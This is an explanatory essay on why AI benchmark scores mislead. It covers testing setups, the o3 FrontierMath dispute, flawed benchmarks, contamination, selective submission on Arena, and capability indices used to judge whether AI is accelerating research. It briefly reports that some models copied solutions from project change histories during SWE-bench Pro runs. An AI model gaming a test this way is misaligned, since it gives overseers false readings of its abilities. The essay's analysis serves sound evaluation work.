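GPQA Diamond is among the simplest benchmarks, but testers still run it in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular implementations, which all use different prompts and have default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on a test of this size.

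Agents need a harness, tools and a computer to work on, as well as a prompt. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference for its own model on a customer-service test, depending on which of two programming interfaces the tester uses.

The computing setup can affect the result. Anthropic found that if a testing system enforces a strict memory limit, a brief spike in memory use can kill a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. The official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, uses a more lenient system. OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on those 477 could correspond to between 67% and 71% on the full set.

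Outside testers often run open-weight models through a hosting company, which adds another source of error. Epoch AI ran the same models through several hosts and found that some returned empty or truncated answers. In one case, the host never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester who didn't notice such a problem would publish a score that is too low, making it look as if the developer had exaggerated.

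### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a benchmark score concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, while most rival models solved around 2%. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10%.

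The two tests differed in at least three ways. First, they used different models. ARC Prize, a group that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, had tested a preview of o3 in December. OpenAI later confirmed to the group that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products.

The computing budget also differed. OpenAI's research chief said during the December livestream that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public version would not offer this level of compute. Epoch AI suspected that OpenAI had also used a more powerful harness.

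The two tests may also have used different problems. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180, while Epoch's own test had 290. This can't explain the whole gap if the larger set includes the smaller one. A model that solves 25% of the 180 problems has solved 45, which is 15.5% of 290 even if it fails every additional problem. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model and its computing budget.

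The original score was therefore probably genuine, but it came from a system the public never got to use. An assessor who quoted it in early 2025 as a measure of the coming product would have overstated the product's performance by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI had mentioned the special settings aloud on a livestream, where they were easy to miss.

Epoch AI is only partly independent of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. The arrangement drew attention to OpenAI's possible advantage on the test, but Epoch AI still published a score that embarrassed OpenAI, its funder.

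Neither o3 score is comparable with current ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a major revision on June 12, 2026, that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total. The benchmark now has 338 problems. Epoch AI also publishes the limit for its own runs, which is a million tokens (word fragments) per problem.

### Tests that make a model look too weak

In the Claude and o3 cases, the outside tester got a lower score than the developer. For dangerous abilities, a score that is too low is more worrying than one that is too high, because a developer can use it to argue that a model is safe. A model may do badly on a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the tester gave it poor tools, too little time or only one attempt.

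The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet got very different scores on the same benchmark depending on who ran the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built RE-Bench to measure how well agents do AI research engineering. A score of 0 matches the quality of the code the agent starts with, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the new model scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.21. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the older model on the same part.

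The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and part of the gap may come from different time limits or numbers of attempts. Still, someone who read only Anthropic's figures would have thought the older model less than half as capable as METR had found it. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's score for the same model was ten points higher than Epoch AI's, so a developer's scores for one model can be too low on one benchmark and too high on another.

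The gap was even larger in Meta's tests of hacking ability. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests on which language models did poorly, and treated such low scores as evidence against dangerous abilities. Google's Project Zero, which searches for software flaws, reran some of the tests and let models browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, as a human security researcher would. The top score on one group of tests, involving a common type of memory error, rose from 5% to 100%.

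The test programs were short and artificial, so this didn't show that the models were dangerous hackers. Meta may well have been right that the risk was low at the time, but its low scores were poor evidence for that because they mostly reflected the models' lack of tools.

The number of attempts can affect a score as much as the tools do. A model that solves a task on one try in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, with a single attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

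Developers can avoid much of this confusion by publishing results for more than one setup. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* does this for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks with the standard limit of 15 steps, and 22% after Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps. With both results, readers can see that 14.9% was not the limit of what the model could do.

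## What can be wrong with a benchmark when the score is accurate?

An accurate score can still mislead if the test itself has a fault, because rerunning the test repeats the fault. In 2025 and 2026, several popular benchmarks turned out to have faults large enough to change what their scores mean.

### Faulty questions and graders

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the fix. The model writes its own fix, which is graded by running hidden tests taken from the project. OpenAI assembled the 500 problems from an older benchmark in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each one. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same.

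OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit behind this decision. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often the tests were too narrow. One problem is to write a tool that can read Python type hints, but the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix with a different name fails. Other tests were too broad. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

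The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, so it is easy to misquote. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

Even 16.4% is enough to distort the highest scores. If a model can pass those 82 problems only through luck or memory, the highest score it can earn by skill is 83.6%. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but this may have been because scores were nearing that limit, not because AI progress was slowing.

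Humanity's Last Exam has a similar problem with its answer key. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of academic fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that develops AI for science, compared the biology and chemistry answers with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse judged about 29% of those answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

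The benchmark's creators dispute FutureHouse's figure but accept that there is a problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports that experts disputed 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, so part of the disagreement with FutureHouse may be about definitions. The original review had a five-minute limit per question, which is short for questions meant to be too hard for the best AI models. Phan and colleagues have since started HLE-Rolling, a version that they can keep updating.

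Alibaba, which develops AI models itself, published a larger revision. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed lesser defects such as confusing notation, so not all 1,143 questions had wrong answers. Eight leading models scored 7–10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30–40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up roughly a quarter of the set, close to FutureHouse's figure.

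Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath, which affected 42% of the problems, also raised scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that the ranking of models stayed similar. For example, several models correctly solved one of the public sample problems as written but got no credit, because its author had a different problem in mind.

All these corrections raise scores, partly because of how people look for errors. OpenAI audited problems that o3 failed, and Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the answer key to flag possible errors. If the key contains a mistake that the models also make, neither method is likely to find it. Corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

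Replacing a faulty benchmark doesn't always help. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author had told the maintainers and received no reply.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best score had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks are sound by the engineers' count, so a model that passed 587 must have passed at least 105 broken ones.

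Some of those passes are easy to explain, because the broken tasks include some with tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the instructions were vague or misleading or the tests required unstated details. A model might guess such details from the surrounding code, but it might also have seen the answer.

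The best remedy for faulty questions is to have several experts check each one, ideally after strong models have attempted it, because the models' attempts help show which questions may be faulty. AI has greatly reduced the cost of these checks. An assessor who can't do them can at least search for a published audit, and should not treat "verified" in a benchmark's name as a substitute.

### Contamination

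Contamination usually happens without bad intent. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public code repositories, which also contain the human fixes. AI developers train models on public code, so the fixes enter the training data. Release notes and online discussions of a benchmark are also sources of contamination.

OpenAI first noticed the effect in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best published score. One of them, a task on the Django software, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in around version 4.1 of Django.

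To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and let it change its approach when a question failed. One AI judge rated how much the other model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced some original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of both when given only a task's identification number.

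This kind of probing can prove that a model has seen a question, but not that it hasn't, because a model may have learned something useful from an answer without being able to recite it. Probing also doesn't show how many points contamination added, so an assessor can't subtract them from the score.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can also reveal contamination. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for this purpose. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably been exposed to the public ones.

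Models can also find answers during a test, which inflates the score just as contamination does. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. This is fairly easy to prevent. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the later change history and cuts off network access.

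Contamination is hard to prevent. Benchmark creators can put questions behind a password or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the questions and filter them out. Both measures rely on other people's cooperation. Keeping the questions private is safer, but then outsiders can't inspect them.

Keeping a benchmark's questions private can make its errors harder for outsiders to find. Outsiders could read only 12 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, and the scale of its errors became clear only when Epoch AI conducted its own review in 2026. Most questions in Humanity's Last Exam were public, and FutureHouse found its errors within a year. Some companies may also have access to private questions, as OpenAI does to part of FrontierMath, where its access is exclusive.

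A reasonable compromise would be for outside experts to check a random sample of the private questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate. If 42% of the questions are faulty, a sample of 30 would contain about 13 faulty ones. That is more than enough to show a serious problem, and the experts would see only those 30 questions.

### Selective submission

A developer can improve a published score by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice on Arena, the voting site then called Chatbot Arena, and found that some developers could test many variants there in private. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

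Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They also ran an experiment whose result doesn't depend on anyone's motives, in which they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points. Suppose a developer submits *N* equally good variants and publishes the highest measured rating. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, so through luck alone the published rating will exceed the true one by an average of about 10 × *m* points, where *m* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution.

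| Equal variants tested | *m* | Expected gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |

A 20-point gain is modest, since a model rated 20 points higher should win only about 53% of votes. But it can easily move a model up several places when its rivals have similar ratings. It could not account for the 49-point gap between the top closed and open models in the 2026 AI Index.

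Meta's variants were presumably not equal, so the table doesn't show how much Meta gained. When variants differ, the developer benefits from luck and from picking the variant that voters really prefer. Singh and colleagues simulated this situation and found larger gains, but report them inconsistently. In one place, 10 variants add about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants add about 50 points.

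Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a developer releases. The Decoder reports that they also dispute the claim that submitting several variants automatically gives a developer an advantage. Publishing only the released model's score does not answer the criticism if the developer uses the scores to choose which variant to release, because the published score is still the highest of several. The programmer Simon Willison made much the same objection at the time.

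The rule didn't work as intended for Llama 4, either. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The operators then added the version that the public could download.

Arena's *Our response* makes a better argument, which is that the bias fades quickly as new votes arrive. This is true of the luck in the table, because the new votes aren't used to choose the variant. Suppose a model has 2,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release. If Arena pools them, an initial gain of 20 points falls to about 10, and it keeps shrinking as more votes come in.

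Arena promised to let every developer test several variants. If a developer tests more than 10 in parallel, Arena also promised to mark the model's rating as "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. These are improvements, but a developer that tests exactly 10 variants avoids the label and could still gain about 15 points from luck. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private variants. By September 2025 the site, then called LMArena, kept a public log of changes to its method and limited the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

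Collecting new votes on Arena doesn't correct for a developer tailoring its model to the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test based on Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little to improve performance on other tasks. An assessor could reproduce the higher win rate and still be wrong to conclude that the model had become more capable in general.

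### Weak construct validity

A benchmark may have correct answers, no contamination and no selective submission, and still not measure the ability an assessment is about. In November 2025, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute published *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues), a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks are meant to measure abilities such as reasoning or safety, which have no agreed definition. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators define what they want to measure and then justify their choice of tasks.

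Scoring rules can also weaken validity. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam give no credit to a model that admits it doesn't know. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 questions out of 100. One leaves the other 60 blank, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores 46% and the first 40%, although the second gave 54 wrong answers and the first gave none. For a hospital or a court, the first is probably the better choice. An assessor can correct for this by looking at the number of wrong answers as well as right ones.

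Construct validity matters most when a benchmark score is supposed to indicate danger. In 2025, Epoch AI examined whether AI companies' biology tests measure the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. It found that public benchmarks provide limited evidence of this risk, largely because written questions capture little of the practical difficulty. Someone who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail to grow one, and would also need equipment and materials.

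Humanity's Last Exam is even less suitable for assessing weapons risk. It includes biology questions, but Phan and colleagues barred questions about weapons, so a model's biology score doesn't cover the most relevant material. They also caution that a high score would not by itself show that a model can do research autonomously.

Biology benchmarks still have some use. A model that lacks the basic knowledge for a task probably can't guide a novice through it, so a low score is some evidence of safety, provided that the testers tried hard to elicit the model's abilities and the answer key is sound. A high score removes that reassurance but doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. To test for danger, researchers would need to study something closer to the real task, such as whether novices with access to the model do better at harmless laboratory work than novices without it.

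### Amending an assessment after a benchmark changes

Assessments stay in circulation after the benchmarks they rely on have been corrected or retired. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that its public dashboard would track the benchmark to help "ground AI safety discussions". This was a sensible choice when SWE-bench Verified was reaching its limit. Anyone reading the announcement now also needs to know that OpenAI considers about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks broken.

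Errors in a benchmark affect some old claims more than others. The FrontierMath correction left the ranking of models much the same, so a claim that one model was better at mathematics than another is probably still right if the gap was large. Earlier figures for the share of hard problems that models could solve are probably too low. For SWE-bench Verified, claims about a slowdown in late 2025 are the least reliable, because the faulty tests limited further gains in scores.

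Adding the average change to an old score, such as 7–10 points for Humanity's Last Exam, is a bad way to repair it because corrections to the benchmark affect models differently. A model that had memorised a faulty answer might lose points while others gain them. Old and new scores also shouldn't appear on the same trend line, since some of the apparent progress would come from the correction. Any index that includes the benchmark has the same problem.

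The right way to fix a benchmark problem depends on where the error was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026. In one problem the grader was wrong, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers, and five model entries gained credit. In the other the question was wrong, so the saved answers could not be reused. Epoch AI gave the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. The set has 48 private problems, so each correction raised the score of a model that gained credit by about two percentage points.

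That page is also a good model for amending an assessment. Epoch AI has kept the old version online, labelled it as old and listed the changes by date, so a reader who finds an old score can still tell what it meant. An assessor can likewise keep the original figure and add a dated note giving the benchmark version, the fault, whether the fault probably raised or lowered the score, and the corrected score if there is one.

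Sometimes a benchmark's errors are known before corrected scores are available. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, but corrected scores weren't available until a month later. During that month, an assessor who had used a FrontierMath score as background evidence could simply have added the warning. An assessor whose conclusion depended on the score should have marked that conclusion as provisional and looked for other evidence, because the eventual correction covered more problems than the warning had suggested.

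## What happens when scores from many sources are combined?

A correction to one benchmark can affect assessments that never mention it, because some assessors use an index that merges scores from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its general capability. Anthropic uses an internal version to judge whether AI progress is speeding up.

Most models have only a few tests in common, and a test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones score near 100%. These indices can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark suits both. But readers can no longer see which scores the combined number depends on or who produced them.

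### From scattered scores to one number

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard one and scores 40%. B would probably beat A on the easy one too. The index is calculated by making this kind of inference for all models and benchmarks at once.

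Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

- *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and contains the same formula. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the work, and two of its researchers took part.

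A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI builds the index in six steps:

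1. **Collect scores.** Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models as of September 2026. Epoch AI ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took 32 from outside leaderboards and took 14 from developers' reports.
2. **Rescale them.** Random guessing becomes 0%, and the highest score possible on a benchmark with known errors becomes 100%. Epoch AI puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a score of 30% on it becomes 50%.
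3. **Keep the best result.** If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different hosts or levels of reasoning effort, only the highest counts.
4. **Drop models with too little data.** A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.
5. **Fit the formula.** Software estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for values that match the observed scores. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand.
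6. **Fix the scale.** Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters in the formula, so adding 10 to all of them would change nothing. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model. The Epoch AI staff page for Alexander Barry, who leads work on the index, dates the report on this change to November 4, 2026.

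The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so the fit had to fill many gaps. The formula still predicted scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

Some of the steps that prepare scores for combination can magnify errors. On a test with four answer options, correcting for guessing increases a five-point error to 6.7 points. Keeping only each model's best result favours models with more runs, just as testing many variants helps a developer on Arena. It is still a sensible choice for an index of models' best performance, because a faulty host usually lowers a model's score.

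Only the differences between ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so one point corresponds to nearly four weeks of progress. In the same data, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7. Both scores have a margin of about three points in each direction, so the models' order could easily be wrong.

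ECI values also change over time. Epoch AI warns that a refit can slightly change a model's value even when the model's own scores haven't changed. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore give the date and the margin of error.

### How far one wrong score moves the result

The formula also shows how much damage a wrong score can do. Suppose a model has taken only one benchmark, whose difficulty and slope are known. If its score is *p*, its estimated capability is:

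*C* = *D* + (1/*α*) × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

For a small error Δ*p*, the estimate shifts by about Δ*p* / (*α* × *p*(1 − *p*)). If the slope *α* is 1 and the score is inflated by five points, the shift is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20 units at a true score of 50%, and 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.56 units at 90%. The approximation is poor near the top of the scale, where the curve flattens quickly, and the full formula gives a shift of 0.75 between 90% and 95%.

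| Score before and after inflation | Shift, small-error approximation (slope 1) | Exact shift (slope 1) | Exact shift in ECI points, slope 0.21 | Exact shift in ECI points, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 55% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 90% → 95% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 9.3 |

At 14 points a year, the largest of these shifts would make a model look eight months more advanced than it is.

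Adding benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable if their errors are independent. If a model scores about 50% on each of ten benchmarks with the same slope, inflating one score by five points moves the estimate by 0.02 units, a tenth as much as it would with only one benchmark. Inflating all ten scores by five points moves the estimate by the full 0.20 units, and the same would happen with a hundred equally inflated scores.

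In practice, benchmarks often share part of their error. If each benchmark's error has standard deviation *s* and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, the error in the average of *n* benchmarks has standard deviation *s* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*). With *s* = 0.20 and 16 benchmarks, this is 0.05 if the errors are independent. If their correlation is 0.25, it is 0.11, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 0.10.

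A wrong score near the ceiling does less harm when better evidence is available. Suppose a model's true scores are 50% on one benchmark and 90% on another, both with a slope of 1. In a least-squares fit, inflating the 90% score by five points moves the capability estimate by only 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the 50% score, because predicted scores change less with capability near the ceiling. Epoch AI's current method assumes that scores near 0% or 100% contain less noise, so it gives them relatively more weight than least squares did.

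This protection disappears when a model scores near the maximum on almost every benchmark, as the strongest models often do. Epoch AI's rule about four scores between 10% and 90% helps avoid the worst cases.

### Errors that many benchmarks share

Developers can inflate several scores at once by training their models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't correct the error.

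Selective reporting is another error that sources may share. To counter it, Epoch AI runs its own tests and uses leaderboards that publish results whatever the outcome. The risk for new models is also small because all but one of the 14 benchmarks with developer-reported scores, Cybench, are old tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, which mainly help to place older models.

A leaderboard score isn't always an outside measurement, however. The 32 leaderboards include ExploitBench, whose Claude results come from Anthropic's own runs.

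Some benchmarks also overlap. The index includes two versions of ARC-AGI, two of OSWorld and several sets of FrontierMath problems. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves effectively doubles its weight. A flaw common to both versions would count twice. Epoch AI avoids some of this double counting by using only the newer FrontierMath score when a model has scores on both versions of a set.

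Even if all the underlying scores are accurate, a single combined number can mislead someone who cares about a particular ability. According to a summary on Epoch AI's staff page, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the general index in September 2026, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. A specialised model can also get a low general score while being very capable in its own field, so an assessor worried about hacking should use Epoch AI's separate cyber index or, better, the hacking tests themselves.

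### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI in the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to check whether AI is dramatically accelerating AI research, which it interprets as doubling the pace of progress. An index that covers several years of models is one way to look for a change in that pace.

The index combines scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public dataset, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Outsiders can repeat the method on public scores, but they can't reproduce the published values. Anthropic warns that only a few models and tests connect the internal data to the public data, so the index's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

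When so few models link the two sets of benchmarks, errors in their scores can distort the placement of other models. If the only link is two Claude models, and inflated public scores place both three points too high, the fit would overestimate the difficulty of the internal benchmarks by about three points. This is because the two models' scores on those benchmarks would seem to come from stronger models. Every Claude model placed mainly by internal tests would then end up about three points too high compared with its competitors, and running more internal tests would not reveal the mistake.

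Comparing Claude models with each other is safer. Anthropic divides the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate, and an error that shifts all Claude models' combined scores by the same amount does not affect that ratio. The error would affect it if the older models' scores depended mainly on public tests and the newer models' scores mainly on internal tests.

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models Anthropic used as the point where the trend changes. Anthropic had described the index as a way to rule out acceleration by AI, because AI could not have sped up progress if overall progress had not sped up. This time progress had sped up, so the index could not rule out that AI contributed.

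Anthropic therefore argued that AI had not caused the change:

- Interviews with the staff involved attributed the gains to human research. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, and also the part it can least substantiate in public.
- The index looks backward. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power.
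- Early reports of major research contributions by the model had shrunk on closer inspection.

These arguments are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is private. Outside readers can examine how the index works, though they still have to trust Anthropic on the deciding question.

The acceleration itself was also uncertain. Ho and colleagues tested a similar detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study. Anthropic also fitted the earlier trend to only eight models, according to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months ahead of it, while Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

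Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It also had few benchmarks that were hard enough for the model. It checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and found that the ratio stayed relatively stable.

The index's error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks. If the index were a simple average, the results would vary half as much (√(0.2/0.8) = 0.5) as they would with entirely new sets of benchmarks of the same kind. The index isn't a simple average, so this factor is rough. Reselecting benchmarks also can't reveal an error common to all of them, such as a flaw in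 Anthropic's own testing software.

By September 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had come to regard the Mythos Preview jump as a one-time shift, because later models had improved at roughly the old pace from a higher starting point. Quoting the April figure of 4.3 alone would therefore give a badly outdated picture of the trend. Anthropic also noted that each update refits the whole index, so new values don't exactly match those in earlier cards.

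The September card also shows how much the choice of tests matters. Anthropic scores Claude Opus 5 at 160.7 and Claude Mythos 5 at 159.5. In Epoch AI's public data, Opus 5 scores lower than Claude Fable 5, the public release of Mythos 5, at 161.6 to 162.5. All these differences are well within the margins of error.

According to its statement in the card, METR also based its pre-release assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on outside data: information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and background knowledge of earlier models. It added a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research, and said that the purpose of the work was not to verify Anthropic's claims about its thresholds.

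The dispute sharpened in November 2026, when the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to Anthropic's decision that its next model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold. The post cites a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because the estimate is so close to 2, even a modest error in the underlying data could change the conclusion.

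### Borrowing METR's time horizons

METR publishes a different summary of AI progress, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Hours are easier to grasp than index points, so other researchers often translate their results into time horizons.

Ho and colleagues did this by fitting a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons. They used about 60% of the models to fit the line and the rest to test it, and it explained 85% of the variation. On their scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the relationship is:

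time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Capability had been growing by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that growth to October 2028 gave a score of around 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper calls the forecast naive and mentions that slower growth in computing power, or AI's own contribution to research, could make it wrong.

The conversion magnifies small differences. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the horizon by a factor of e^0.369, or about 1.45. The paper gives the horizon's doubling time as about five months in the text and about four in a footnote. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 150 with a five-month doubling time and about 500 with a four-month one.

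It is also unclear what "17 weeks" means. The formula gives GPT-5 a value of 181, which is plausible only if the unit is minutes. At a score of 4.4, it gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, and neither matches the forecast of 17. Rounding may account for part of the difference, but someone planning policy around this forecast would need to know which kind of week it uses.

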